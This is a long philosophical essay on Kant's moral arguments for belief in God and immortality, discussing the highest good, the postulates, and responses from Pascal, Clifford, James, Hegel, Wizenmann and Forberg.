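According to Kant, even a person who is wholly indifferent to morality cannot be certain that there is no God and no future life. Kant thinks this uncertainty is enough to make him afraid, and that the fear may restrain him from doing wrong. Kant calls this "negative belief" and admits that it cannot produce good character (A829–30/B857–8).

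### The conditions for believing

Chignell gives a separate list of conditions for each kind of belief. The lists overlap enough to combine. A person may believe a proposition without sufficient evidence if:

1. She has adopted an end that is appropriate in her situation. For moral belief, it must be an end that morality requires of everyone.
2. She can achieve the end only if she firmly assents to this proposition or, for pragmatic and doctrinal belief, to one of its alternatives.
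3. The proposition does not contradict itself, and she does not have sufficient evidence for or against it. For moral belief, it must be impossible for her to have such evidence.
4. Any evidence she does have makes the proposition at least as likely as each of the alternatives. Moral belief does not have this condition, since there is no evidence to compare.

The third condition prevents anyone from using an aim to override what she knows, and the first rules out ordinary wishful thinking. Thomas Wizenmann objected in 1787 that a man in love with a perfect beauty he had imagined could argue from his need for her that she really existed. Kant agreed that the lover's argument fails, but replied that his own argument started from a need of reason, which the moral law imposes on everyone, and not from an inclination (5:143–4n). This reply depends on the claim that the moral law imposes such a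 need.

Other scholars would change the list. Gava and Höwing say that someone who has the end is required to assent, whereas Chignell says that she is permitted to. Willaschek would drop "firmly", but Lawrence Pasternack thinks firmness is part of what Kant means by belief. Höwing finds this hard to reconcile with Kant's statement that pragmatic belief can have a small degree.

The second condition also covers two different situations. In the first, conviction helps to bring about success, as it does for the climber. In the second, the end is achievable only if the proposition is true, but believing the proposition does not make it true. The doctor's assent does not give the patient consumption, and belief in God does not bring God into existence. Here the argument is that one cannot rationally pursue an end while doubting that it can be achieved. Kant's wording fits the second situation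 better, since he speaks of assuming the conditions under which an end can be attained (A823–4/B851–2). But the case for belief is weaker there, because the castaway could still look for water without believing he will find any, whereas the climber fails without his conviction.

### Crusius and Basedow

Others had linked assent to our ends before Kant. In the 1740s, the Leipzig philosopher Christian August Crusius defined belief as letting a proposition count as true and being ready to act on it. Gava shows that Crusius also distinguished ends of prudence, which we happen to desire, from ends of justice, which we owe to God. Crusius held that either kind could justify full assent to something merely probable, and he gave the "evaluation of most diseases" as an example involving prudence. He added that the justification is stronger the more important the end is and the harder it is to remain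 neutral. Kant never states this rule, but his example of the doctor who cannot delay treatment illustrates it.

Gava concludes that Crusius very probably influenced Kant. The inference is reasonable, since Kant owned two of Crusius's books and mentioned in lectures Crusius's logic book, which contains the remark about diseases, but the resemblance is still the main evidence. One important difference is that Kant could argue from moral obligation to God's existence, because he derived obligation from reason alone. Crusius thought that obligation came from God's will, so the same argument would have been circular for him.

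In the 1760s, the educational reformer Johann Bernhard Basedow came even closer to Kant's moral arguments for God and immortality. He wrote of a duty to believe. Kant denied that such a duty could exist and called commanded belief an absurdity (5:144).

### Can we believe at will?

One reason to deny a duty to believe is that we can't believe things at will. Kant remarks that if the will could act directly on our convictions, we would constantly invent happy states of affairs for ourselves and take them to be true (9:73–4). Anyone who follows a proof in geometry has to accept the result whether she likes it or not. She can choose only whether to look for proofs and how carefully to examine them.

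Yet Kant repeatedly calls belief in God free. The *Critique of the Power of Judgment* describes it as a "free affirmation" (5:472), and the *Critique of Practical Reason* leaves it to our choice (5:145). Chignell reconciles these statements by suggesting that belief in Kant's sense need not be what we now call belief. We cannot decide to feel that something is true, but when the evidence is insufficient we can decide to accept it, which means relying on it when we reason, asserting it and defending it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent in this sense. She can drop that assumption when the trial ends, however, so Kantian acceptance would have to go further.

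Gava doubts that the feeling of truth is absent. On his reading, Crusius thought that evidence and ends could produce the same state of mind. Kant says something similar when he writes that a person's belief is firmer and livelier the greater his moral sentiment (9:70). This does not mean that reason commands anyone to have a feeling. Someone who tries to bring about a just world while thinking it impossible has incoherent attitudes, and if she comes to believe it possible, her belief is justified.

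Gava's reading fits the Canon better, where Kant says that he will "inevitably" believe in God (A828/B856). If a belief is inevitable, it is hard to see how it can be free. The most natural answer is that the person is free in committing herself to the moral law. No evidence forces her to believe in God, but Kant thinks that once she has made the commitment, she cannot consistently withhold belief.

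Insole shows that a belief we choose need not be half-hearted, or a mere policy of behaving as if there were a God. Thomas Aquinas taught in the thirteenth century that in matters of faith the will settles what evidence leaves open, and that the believer holds to it as firmly as to something she knows. Kant probably met versions of this view in Locke and Leibniz, but he rejected the further doctrine that God's grace moves the will to believe. For Kant, the affirmation has to be the person's own act.

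### Pascal, Clifford and James

The best-known argument for believing in God without evidence is Blaise Pascal's wager, in the *Pensées* (1670). Pascal held that reason cannot determine whether God exists and that we have to bet one way or the other. If we bet on God and are right, we gain infinite happiness, and if we are wrong, we lose something finite. So as long as the probability that God exists is not zero, the average gain from believing is infinite. Pascal advises readers who accept this but cannot believe to behave like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

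Kant agrees with Pascal that theoretical reason cannot settle whether God exists and that practical considerations may. But Pascal's bettor needs a probability, which Kant says we do not have, and she believes for the sake of her own happiness. Merle contrasts Pascal's infinite gain with the infinite loss that Kant's unbeliever faces. More basically, Kant's believer is not comparing outcomes for herself at all. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant condemns people who profess doctrines because it is safer, reasoning that they gain if the doctrines are true and lose nothing if they are false. He thinks they are dishonest because they declare as certain what they know to be uncertain (6:188–9). Only his "negative belief" resembles the wager, and he does not regard it as a moral attitude.

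Kant's argument also avoids the familiar objection that Pascal's wager equally supports belief in any god who offers an infinite reward, including one who rewards only atheists. Since Kant starts from the moral law, his argument supports belief only in a God who cares about virtue.

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford rejected all such arguments in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and Clifford says the owner is guilty of their deaths although he sincerely believed it was safe. He adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. He concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

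Kant would also condemn the shipowner. The owner's belief is a clear case of persuasion, and he could have had the ship inspected. Kant also says that we must know an action is permissible, not merely hold the opinion that it is, before we do it (A823/B851). Kant and Clifford need not disagree much about the doctor. Clifford allows that we must often act on probabilities, so he could tell her to treat the patient and withhold belief. They disagree about God. Clifford worried that unsupported beliefs make people credulous and weaken the habit of testing things. Kant could answer that he permits moral belief only where there is nothing to test. But Clifford thinks nobody should hold a belief about a question that nobody can investigate, and Kant can resist this only by showing that morality does not allow us to leave the question open.

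William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He argues that we aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that someone who never believes without sufficient evidence sacrifices the first aim to the second. When evidence cannot settle a question, James allows our feelings to decide it, provided that the choice is living (both answers seem possible to us), forced (we cannot avoid choosing) and momentous (the matter is important). He adds that some facts depend on our believing in them first. For example, someone who won't act friendly until he has proof that others like him may never make a friend.

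James's forced choice is close to the doctor's situation, and like Kant he applies the argument to religion. But for Kant, belief in God does not help to make itself true, as belief in a friendship can. They also differ over whose belief the argument justifies. James lets a person's temperament decide among the answers that her upbringing makes seem possible, so he can say that a believer and an atheist are each within their rights. Kant's argument, if it succeeds, applies to everybody who is bound by the moral law. He therefore has to show, as James does not, that a person who takes her duties seriously cannot consistently do without belief in God.

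## How does Kant argue from moral duty to belief in God and immortality?

Kant gives his fullest argument for belief in God in the second half of the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He argues that morality requires us to pursue an aim that nobody could attain unless God existed and the soul were immortal, and concludes that anyone who adopts this aim has to accept both. He does not derive our duties from God's commands. Kant says in the preface that God and immortality are conditions only of the object that a will obeying the moral law must have, not of the law itself (5:4), so a person who believes in neither still has all her duties.

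### What a good person aims at

If an employer orders a clerk to falsify the accounts, Kant thinks she ought to refuse, whatever happens to her afterwards. But people act for the sake of something, and we can ask what the world would be like if everything good people aim at came about. In theoretical inquiry, reason looks for something unconditioned that would complete a series. Kant thinks it similarly looks for a complete object of the moral will (5:108), which he calls the highest good.

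Virtue comes first in the highest good because its goodness depends on nothing further, while happiness is good only in someone who acts rightly. But beings like us also need happiness. Kant imagines a rational being with the power to arrange everything, who could not wholly will that someone who needs and deserves happiness should go without it (5:110). Suppose the clerk loses her job, falls ill and dies poor, while a colleague who falsifies the accounts in her place retires rich. An onlooker with nothing to gain would think this ought not to have happened. In the highest good, therefore, people are virtuous and each is happy in proportion to her virtue.

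Many readers would like the clerk to be better off without wanting the colleague to be miserable. Andrews Reath and Paul Guyer hold that Kant later dropped the strict proportion and thought of the highest good as the most virtue together with the most happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Religion* (2004), they rely on a 1793 essay in which Kant speaks of universal happiness joined with the purest morality. But Kant adds in a note that he means only happiness in proportion to a person's worthiness (8:279–80).

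The ancient schools treated the connection between virtue and happiness as a matter of definition. According to Kant, the Epicureans held that pursuing one's own happiness wisely is already virtue, and the Stoics held that being aware of one's virtue is already happiness (5:111). He thinks both were wrong. The clerk may have what he calls self-contentment, the satisfaction of having mastered her desires (5:117–18), but this does not pay her rent or cure her illness.

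If virtue and happiness are different things but go together, one must cause the other. The desire for happiness cannot make anyone virtuous, because someone who is honest only when honesty pays has no virtue. Virtue does not reliably make anyone happy either, since what happens to us depends on the laws of nature and our skill in using them, not on our intentions (5:113). Kant calls this difficulty the antinomy of practical reason. If it had no solution, he says, the moral law would require us to promote something imaginary and would itself be false (5:114). He answers that virtue fails to produce happiness only if we consider the natural world by itself. If nature has an author outside it, that author could connect the two (5:115).

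Lewis White Beck, in his 1960 commentary on the *Critique of Practical Reason*, doubted that we have a separate duty to promote the highest good. If a clerk fired for refusing to commit fraud asks how to promote it, the answer is that she must do her duty, which she already knew. Beck says that distributing happiness according to desert is a task for a moral governor of the universe, not for human beings. He understates what people can do, since a judge can order the firm to take the clerk back, and a legislature can protect employees who refuse to commit fraud. But no judge can see how virtuous she is, so people cannot make happiness exactly proportionate to virtue.

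Kant could concede that the highest good requires no actions beyond those we already owe, and say that it gives those actions a single purpose. He would then have to explain why everyone must have this purpose, and his reason is that the moral will, like theoretical reason, demands a complete and unconditioned whole. In theoretical inquiry, however, he let this demand direct our search but refused to infer that a complete series exists. A critic can ask for the same restraint in morality, where we could do each duty as it comes and improve what we can without assuming that the whole is attainable. Kant's best answer is that we are trying to bring about the highest good, and that nobody can sincerely try to bring about what she thinks impossible.

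### From duty to God

Kant argues for God's existence (5:124–5) in roughly these steps:

1. We have a duty to promote the highest good as far as we can.
2. We cannot have a duty to promote something impossible, so the highest good must be possible.
3. People are happy when everything goes as they wish, and this requires nature to suit their purposes. The moral law tells us what to do whether or not nature suits us. We did not make nature, and we cannot bring it into line with what people deserve. So neither the moral law nor our own power connects happiness with virtue.
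4. The highest good is therefore possible only if nature has a cause distinct from it that makes happiness correspond to virtue.
5. This cause must respond to people's motives and not just to their behaviour, since a clerk who is honest only for fear of discovery is not virtuous. It must therefore have understanding and will.
6. A cause of nature that acts by understanding and will is God. Anyone who accepts the duty therefore has to accept that God exists.

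Kant calls this conclusion a moral necessity, but only in the sense that we need to accept it to pursue the highest good.

### Attainable, or only not impossible?

Kant relies on the principle that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. We usually apply it by arguing from an inability to the absence of a duty. For example, a man who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Kant argues in the other direction, from the duty to the possibility. Both inferences are valid, so we have to ask whether we are surer of the duty or of the inability. Kant is completely certain of the moral law, but he can transfer this certainty to the highest good only if the law requires us to pursue it. He also says that the law binds us without any support from theories about how the world is ordered (5:142–3). This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that the law would be false if the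 highest good were impossible.

When Kant says that the highest good must be possible, he means possible in the world as it really is, with our actions contributing to it. Guyer argues that we can rationally pursue the highest good as long as the idea of it contains no contradiction, but this condition is too weak. The idea of my jumping across the Atlantic contains no contradiction either, yet it would be foolish to train for it.

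Marcus Willaschek doubts that a person has to believe even this. He describes a man who needs 50 points out of 100 to pass a test and has prepared badly. The man believes neither that he can pass nor that he cannot. He does his best anyway, and nobody would call him irrational. A defender of Kant could reply that the man is only trying his luck, and that he is not really aiming to pass unless he thinks his efforts can succeed. But people often work all night for a test because they do not know whether they can pass it.

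If Willaschek is right, a moral person need only avoid believing that the highest good is impossible, and an agnostic can do that. Kant says that theoretical reason provides no objection to the possibility of the highest good (5:144), so a person can keep an open mind about it without believing in God.

Robert Adams, in "Moral Arguments for Theistic Belief" (1979), gives the argument a different basis. He thinks people lose heart if they believe the history of the universe will probably turn out badly whatever they do. This weakens their will to act well, so believing that the universe has a moral order has a moral advantage, and Adams thinks belief in God gives the best account of such an order. Kant describes a similar danger in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. A righteous man who, like Spinoza, believes in neither God nor a future life sees other honest people suffer poverty, illness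 and untimely death, until one wide grave swallows them all (5:452). Kant says he must either give up his moral end as impossible or assume that God exists.

Adams's argument depends on a claim about human psychology that does not hold for everyone. Many unbelievers have worked for others all their lives without losing heart. This is not a serious problem for Adams, who claims only that belief is an advantage, but Kant needs to show that no conscientious person can do without it.

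### Promoting the highest good and achieving it

Kant sometimes says that we must promote the highest good, and sometimes that we must produce it. None of us could produce it alone, and we cannot have a duty that nobody can carry out. If our duty is only to promote it, all that follows is that each of us can promote it, just as a stonemason can help to build a cathedral whether or not anyone ever finishes it.

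Kant suggests a way between these in his 1793 essay, where he says that the highest good is within our control from one side but not from both, and that we therefore need to believe in a moral ruler of the world and in a future life (8:279). Our part is to become worthy of happiness, and God's part is to distribute it. The mason understands her work as part of a cathedral, and she could no longer do so if she learned that the ground could not support one.

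But the highest good seems less like a bridge, which is useless when half-built, than like a hospital, which does a great deal of good even if it cures only half its patients. If one honest clerk gets her job back, that is good in itself, even if happiness and virtue never match exactly anywhere else. A person can therefore reasonably aim to bring the world closer to the highest good while believing that it will always fall short. Kant could insist that the moral law requires us to aim at the complete highest good, but he would then be relying again on reason's demand for completeness.

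### Why God and not some other cause?

Suppose we must believe that the highest good is attainable. Kant thinks only God could make it so. Its cause must be omniscient to know my conduct and innermost motives in every case, and omnipotent to give each action its fitting consequences (5:140). He considers this an advantage over the argument from design. Since we know only a small part of the world, we can infer from its order a wise and powerful author, but not an all-wise and all-powerful one (5:139).

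Kant later concedes that although we cannot conceive how the ordinary course of nature could match happiness to virtue exactly, we also cannot prove that it doesn't do so by universal laws, without a wise author (5:145). He says we therefore have a choice about how to conceive of the connection, and that a moral interest decides it in favour of God.

The choice is wider than he suggests. Many Buddhists believe that karma, an impersonal law, brings about fitting consequences for good and bad deeds in this life or a later one. They also hold that karma depends on a person's intentions, so it meets Kant's requirement that the cause respond to motives. Kant would object that we cannot understand how a law could do this without a mind behind it. But he also says that no human understanding will ever fathom how the objects of the postulates are possible (5:133–4), so he can't reject karma just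 because it is mysterious. Several gods who always agreed with one another would also serve as the cause.

It is also unclear why a believer has to choose any explanation. I can be confident that a letter will arrive without having a view on whether it will go by train or by air. Someone could likewise trust that virtue and happiness will finally correspond while having no idea how. If Kant's argument succeeds up to this point, it supports belief in a moral order, but it supports belief in God only for people who cannot conceive of a moral order in any other way.

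### The primacy of practical reason

Theoretical reason cannot confirm that God exists, so Kant has to explain why it should accept the proposition from practical reason. He argues that practical reason has primacy (5:119–21). In its theoretical use, reason has an interest in knowing objects as completely as possible, and in its practical use, it has an interest in determining what we should ultimately aim at. The primacy of practical reason means that its interest comes first when the two uses are connected.

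Kant thinks practical reason has a principle of its own, the moral law. If it had only the principles that theoretical reason could supply, theoretical reason would come first. But because the moral law is practical reason's own, theoretical reason must accept any theoretical proposition that belongs inseparably to that law, provided that the proposition contradicts nothing theoretical reason knows. A tax office might likewise accept a court's finding about who owns a house if it needs an answer that only the court can give and its own files do not conflict with the finding.

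Kant restricts the principle to propositions that the moral law requires. If our inclinations could also impose beliefs, he says, everyone would fill reason with dreams to suit his own taste, such as Muhammad's paradise or the mystics' absorption into God (5:120–1). He defends the principle by arguing that one use of reason must come first. Otherwise theoretical reason would admit nothing it could not establish itself, practical reason would try to extend its claims over everything, and reason would conflict with itself. He argues that practical reason must come first because all interest is ultimately practical (5:121).

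Kant appeals to the primacy of practical reason to answer the opponent who asks why an interest of reason should count towards holding anything true. He thinks the interest can settle what we should accept when evidence never could and when we cannot act as we ought without accepting something, though he does not treat it as evidence. But a person who does her duty and suspends judgement about God feels no conflict between the theoretical and practical uses of reason, unless Kant has already shown that her duty requires the belief. The primacy of practical reason therefore cannot make up for a weakness in the earlier steps of his argument.

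### Regulative for theory, constitutive for practice

Kant says that the ideas, which only guide inquiry for theoretical reason, become "immanent and constitutive" for practical reason because they are the grounds that make the highest good possible (5:135). They are immanent in that we use them within the limits of practical reason. The idea of the soul leads to the postulate of immortality, the idea of the world to the postulate of freedom, which the moral law itself presupposes, and the idea of God to the postulate of God's existence (5:132–3).

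An astronomer can study the planets as if a wise author had arranged them without believing that such an author exists. If she accepts the postulate of God's existence, however, she does believe in God. An author of planetary orbits would need skill, but this God must also be good and know what people are thinking. She cannot set her belief in God aside when her research ends, because it rests on a duty she still has.

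Even so, she must not explain the orbits by God, which Kant regards as admitting that one's philosophy has come to an end (5:138). "Constitutive" does not have its theoretical sense here, because we accept that the ideas have objects but gain no insight into what these objects are in themselves. For example, we ascribe understanding and will to God, but human beings understand things through concepts, one thought after another, and are satisfied only if what they will comes to exist. If we leave out all such human features, Kant says, only the word remains for a theory of God (5:137–8). We keep only the relation between understanding and will that we need in order to think of a being who judges and acts by the moral law.

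This counts as a belief in God, though it may seem too little for one. The astronomer can say what difference God's existence makes, namely that people will finally be as happy as they deserve to be. She holds that claim, which is either true or false, to be true.

### The argument for immortality

Kant argues for immortality (5:122–3) as follows:

1. The highest good requires above all that people's dispositions should conform completely to the moral law. Kant calls this conformity holiness.
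2. Since we have a duty to promote the highest good, holiness must be possible.
3. No rational being who has senses and desires is capable of holiness at any moment of its existence.
4. Holiness is therefore possible for us only as endless progress towards it.
5. We can make endless progress only if each of us goes on existing for ever as the same person.
6. Anyone who accepts the duty therefore has to accept that the soul is immortal.

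If we can never be holy at any moment, the principle that we can do whatever we ought seems to imply that we have no duty to be holy. If our duty is only to make progress, we can fulfil it in an ordinary lifetime. Kant answers that God, for whom time is nothing, sees the whole endless series of our progress toward holiness at once, as complete conformity with the law (5:123).

An infinite sum makes some sense of this. If we add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, we never reach 1 in a finite number of steps, but the whole series sums to 1. Similarly, a person could fall short of holiness at every moment while her life as a whole amounted to it. But she could also improve for ever without approaching holiness. If her virtue increased from 0 by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, it would never get past 1/2. Kant must also assume that her shortcomings would shrink towards nothing, and he does not argue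 for this.

Kant had also argued that time belongs only to appearances, which makes it hard to understand what progress after death could be. In "The End of All Things" (1794), he admits that we can't conceive of an existence outside time. He adds that endless progress would also be an endless series of ills. Each state would be worse than the next, so nobody could ever be content (8:335).

Kant had argued differently in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he says that we must assume a future life because the visible world does not distribute happiness according to virtue (A810–11/B838–9). He returned to this argument in the 1790s, and in 1796 he described immortality as the state in which people receive well-being or suffering in proportion to their moral worth (8:418). In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he also wrote of a change of heart, a single unalterable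 decision to put morality before self-interest (6:47–8). A person can make that decision in this life, so she does not seem to need eternity to become worthy of happiness.

Interpreters disagree about how to understand these changes. Guyer holds that Kant dropped the postulate of immortality after 1788, and Reath and Pauline Kleingeld think he came to expect the highest good within this world. Pasternack (2024), in *The Postulate of Immortality in the Critique of Practical Reason (and Beyond)*, argues that Kant never gave up the postulate and always had the same argument for it. Pasternack says that when Kant speaks of the highest good "in the world", "world" means everything that exists, including the afterlife. Kant uses the phrase even in the first sentence of his 1788 argument for immortality. On Pasternack's reading, a future life in 1788 was still meant to provide a place for deserved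 happiness, which Kant says we can attain only in eternity (5:129). God judges whether a person's resolve is so firm that it would never fail, without waiting to see how far she gets.

Pasternack argues convincingly that Kant kept the postulate, but less convincingly that the argument stayed the same. Kant opens his 1788 discussion of God by saying that morality, the first part of the highest good, led to immortality, and that happiness, the second part, must lead to God (5:124). He thus gives the two postulates separate grounds, which he does not do in the 1781 argument.

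But Pasternack agrees with Guyer that if God judges a person's resolve, Kant cannot base immortality on the need for endless striving. The argument of 1781 is therefore the better one. The clerk died poor, and only a life after death could make her happy. As Pasternack points out, the righteous man who resembles Spinoza denies both God and immortality, and believing in God alone would change nothing about the poverty and early deaths he sees. But this argument supports a future life long enough to make up for the clerk's suffering, not an endless one. Kant says a character in perfect accord with the moral law would have infinite worth (5:128), but by his own account no human being ever has such a character.

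Tizzard, in *Why Does Kant Think We Must Believe in the Immortal Soul?* (2019), rejects two common defences of the postulate of immortality. Some interpreters treat the belief as a fact about our psychology, and others as something a moral person cannot deny without contradicting herself. Tizzard argues that we need it because it makes our concept of the highest good richer and more definite. This may explain why Kant was not content with the bare thought of perfect virtue, which tells beings like us little about what achieving it would involve. But making a concept more definite does not show that anything corresponds to it.

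### A need and a wish

Wizenmann, who raised the objection about the lover and his imaginary beauty, was a friend of the philosopher F. H. Jacobi. He died in February 1787, aged 27, the month his objection appeared. In a footnote, Kant praises his subtle and clear mind and answers him by distinguishing a need of reason from an inclination (5:143n). Kant says that a need that comes from inclination cannot make a demand on anyone else, and does not guarantee its object even to the person who has it. Unlike the lover's imaginary beauty, the highest good is something nobody may give up.

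Kant is right that these needs have different sources. But Wizenmann asked whether a need of any kind can show what exists. A man who has promised to repay a loan on Friday has a duty to do so, not just a wish, but he may not conclude that his account holds enough money. Kant could answer that the debtor should check his account, whereas nobody can check whether there is a God. His reply to Wizenmann therefore depends on the claim that no evidence about God is available. Even then, it can show only that a moral person is entitled to assume God's existence, not that the assumption is true. Kant seems to accept this limit, since he has the righteous man say "I will that there be a God" (5:143) and does not claim to have proved God's existence.

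Kant can exclude many of the rival beliefs that other people might try to justify in the same way. Suppose a nationalist thinks that his people have a duty to rule their neighbours, and infers that providence is on their side. Kant would deny that this duty exists, since it could not bind every rational being. The dispute would then be about ethics, where both sides can give reasons.

Kant has more difficulty with people whose moral starting point is close to his own. A Buddhist who thinks that virtue deserves happiness can defend her trust in karma by the same reasoning. A Christian may think that we ought to want everyone to be happy, whether or not they deserve it, and argue in the same way for a God who forgives everyone. Kant could object that happiness without desert is not the highest good, but he would have to show this before his argument could support a God who judges. His reply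 to Wizenmann excludes beliefs that rest on private wishes, but it gives no reason to choose one belief over another when both rest on a sincere view of what everyone ought to aim at.

### Do the postulates make morality insincere?

Arthur Schopenhauer complained that Kant excluded the pursuit of happiness from ethics and then brought it back as the highest good. The complaint has some force against the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant writes that without God and a future world, the ideas of morality would win our approval and admiration but would not move us to act (A813/B841). Pasternack (2017) concludes in *Kant on Faith* that in 1781 Kant still used our interest in happiness to support our interest in morality, and that he did not base belief in God and immortality on practical reason alone until 1788.

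In the later book, Kant says that respect for the moral law must be enough to move us, and that hope and fear would destroy the moral worth of our actions if they became our basic motives (5:129). He thinks it fortunate that we cannot prove God's existence, because if God and eternity stood constantly before our eyes, we would obey the law mostly from fear and behave like puppets (5:147). Insole notes that Kant told his students to thank heaven that our faith is not knowledge.

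A very firm belief might frighten people just as much as knowledge would. Kant answers that the belief springs from a moral disposition (5:146), so a person who has it already cares about doing right. But someone can acquire the belief because of her duties and later do her duties because of the belief. Kant could only say that she has reversed the proper order, and he thinks none of us can be certain of our own motives.

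G. W. F. Hegel made a different charge of insincerity in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He thought that people who hold the Kantian view of morality keep shifting their position and are not serious about anything they say. He called their outlook a whole nest of contradictions, borrowing a phrase Kant had used about the cosmological proof. They say, for example, that nature and morality agree only in a world beyond this one, but whenever they act successfully, they bring about such an agreement here. They say they want the highest good, but they also think morality consists in a struggle against our desires. If the highest good came about, there would be nothing left to struggle against, so they put it off to an infinite distance. And they complain that good people suffer, though they hold that nobody is perfectly good. Hegel inferred that they only want happiness for people they happen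 to favour.

Kant has a fair answer to most of this. If the clerk's honesty saves her colleagues' pensions, nature has agreed with morality in one case, and we can still hope for a world where it always does. A firefighter can sincerely want a city without fires, even though she would have nothing to do there. Moral action would also continue if people no longer had to struggle, because someone who has lost all temptation to steal still respects other people's property. And we can think the clerk's honesty should not have ruined her without thinking she was perfect, since Kant wants happiness to match each person's degree of virtue.

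Hegel's charge is more serious for the 1788 argument for immortality. Kant argues there that holiness must be possible because the moral law requires it, but he allows only endless progress toward it. Someone who accepted this would be trying to reach a state she believed she would never reach. The 1781 argument avoids the problem because it requires a future life only so that people can receive the happiness they deserve.

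## Could hope, or acting as if, replace religious belief?

Imagine a teacher who has run a school in a refugee camp for ten years. The war that filled the camp continues, and many of her pupils have died fighting in it. She thinks she ought to carry on, but Kant has not convinced her that anyone who takes duty seriously must believe in God and a future life. She could still hope that there is a God, act as if there were one, or use the word "God" as a symbol for what morality asks of her. Several philosophers think one of these is enough for a religious life, and some think Kant himself wanted no more. If they are right, that option should help her when she loses heart and let her pray without deceiving herself or anyone else.

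### How little does Kant ask for?

Kant usually asks for belief. He says the ideas of God and immortality gain objective reality through the moral law (5:4). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pasternack and Insole rely on passages like this to argue that Kant's believer is committed to the claim that God really exists. Yuen (2022), in *Kant on Rational Faith and Hope*, adds that belief in Kant's sense is a state of mind and not a way of acting, so we cannot explain it as acting as if something were true.

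But Kant asks for much less in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*. He defines religion as recognising all our duties as divine commands, which he says does not require asserting that God exists. We have no insight into such matters, so people who assert it may well be hypocrites. As far as knowledge goes, the most we can demand of everyone is the thought that it is possible that there is a God (6:154n). Making candidates for office recite a creed, for example, would not show whether they believe it.

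This note leaves the postulate of God's existence in place. Kant also says in it that moral effort presupposes a free, practical faith. He calls this faith assertoric, meaning that the person affirms something rather than merely considering it possible. He had already denied that anyone could have a duty to believe, so we may require only the minimum of people, but he still expects a person who takes her duties seriously to believe more. He adds, however, that this faith needs only the idea of God, without any claim to know that the idea has an object. M. Jamie Ferreira takes Kantian faith to be an as-if attitude without commitment to God's reality, and this remark fits her reading better than most of what Kant wrote does.

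Later in the same book, Kant applies a similar standard to prayer. He distinguishes the spirit of prayer, a heartfelt wish to please God in everything we do, from prayer in words. Someone can have this wish with complete sincerity without claiming to be certain that God exists, because she is trying to influence only herself. If she addresses God in words, she treats him as present, or at least acts as though she were convinced that he is, thinking that this can do no harm and may win her favour. Kant finds this less sincere (6:195–6n). He remarks that if we overheard a man talking to himself, we would be embarrassed and suspect him of a slight fit of madness.

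Kant wrote even more strikingly about God in the notes for a book he began in the mid-1790s and left unfinished when he died in 1804. In these notes, later published as the *Opus postumum*, he says that God is not a being outside me but merely a thought in me (21:145). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they contain hints of a God so closely identified with moral duty that he is no longer beyond the world. Eckart Förster thinks Kant had given up his earlier view, while Guyer and Peter Byrne think he was at last saying openly what he had always meant.

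Neither conclusion is secure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, other notes in the collection present God much as the published books do. Kant also describes the world, and the human being in it, as ideals or objects of thought. If that description implied that God did not exist, it would also imply that the world did not exist. Kant may have been listing the ideas we need to think of ourselves as living in a world, and leaving the question of existence to another part of philosophy. He never revised the notes, so they are weak evidence against what he had published in all three *Critiques*.

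### Forberg and the atheism dispute

In October 1794, King Frederick William II of Prussia reprimanded Kant for distorting and disparaging Christianity, and Kant promised to stop lecturing and writing on religion. In 1798, two younger philosophers influenced by Kant caused a greater scandal. Friedrich Karl Forberg published an essay on the concept of religion in a journal that Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a professor at Jena, edited with Friedrich Niethammer. According to Alkazemi in *Utvikling av religionsbegrepet*, a Norwegian translation of the essay, Forberg had taught at Jena from 1792 to 1796 and was a pupil of Karl Leonhard Reinhold, who had helped to make Kant popular.

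Forberg defines religion as a practical belief that the world has a moral government, meaning that good will finally succeed in it. He considers three grounds for this belief. Experience counts against it, since the world looks as if a good spirit and an evil one were fighting over it and the evil one were usually winning. Theoretical arguments fail for the reasons Kant gave, and Forberg adds that even if order required a builder, a skilled builder need not be a moral ruler. He finds the ground in conscience. A good person wants good to prevail over evil, and Forberg thinks religion arises from this wish alone.

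Forberg compares the good person with a scholar. Scholars want error to disappear, and they go on correcting one another as if everyone could agree, though people are too different ever to agree about everything. A good person cannot prove that justice will ever rule the earth, and nobody can prove that it will not. She may leave the question open while she is only thinking about it, but when she acts, she must proceed as if she had decided that justice was possible. Forberg concludes that we have a duty to act as if we believed in a moral government of the world, but no duty to believe in it.

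He ends by bluntly answering a list of awkward questions. He says that God's existence is uncertain and will remain so, and that an atheist can certainly have religion. He thinks someone can be upright without believing in God, but not without religion, because religion is refusing to despair of the good cause. Judging by experience, the kingdom of God will, in his view, probably never appear on earth.

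In effect, Forberg applies to conduct the as-if use of the idea of God that Kant had recommended for studying nature. Kant thought that conduct needed a postulate instead. In his 1799 defence of the essay, Forberg complained that the usual notion of practical belief let people bring back "through a back door every kind of nonsense" that theoretical philosophy had removed. Edwards (1967) quotes the remark in *Atheismusstreit* and thinks it rules out reading Forberg as a defender of traditional belief.

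Acting as if justice will prevail could be reckless. A belief that the war will end by spring isn't needed for this; if the teacher merely acts as if it will, she may not buy fuel for the next winter. Forberg avoids this problem with a more careful formulation, that we must not act as if we already knew our efforts were useless. The teacher can then plan for a long war and still open the school each morning.

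But Forberg's advice does little for her when she is discouraged, because it tells her to persevere, which is what she finds hard. Forberg accepts this, because he thinks religion is a part of virtue, acquired by practice as patience is, rather than an aid to it. He also accuses those who despair of using a few failures as an excuse for laziness. This may be true of some people, but it is harsh to say to someone who has carried on for ten years and buried her pupils.

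Forberg also leaves her nothing to worship. He says that we can do nothing for a being whose existence will always be uncertain, and that we have no duties to God. Kant agrees that we have no such duties, since God can receive nothing from us (6:154n), but he keeps the wish to please God. It is hard to sincerely wish to please someone without any view on whether he exists.

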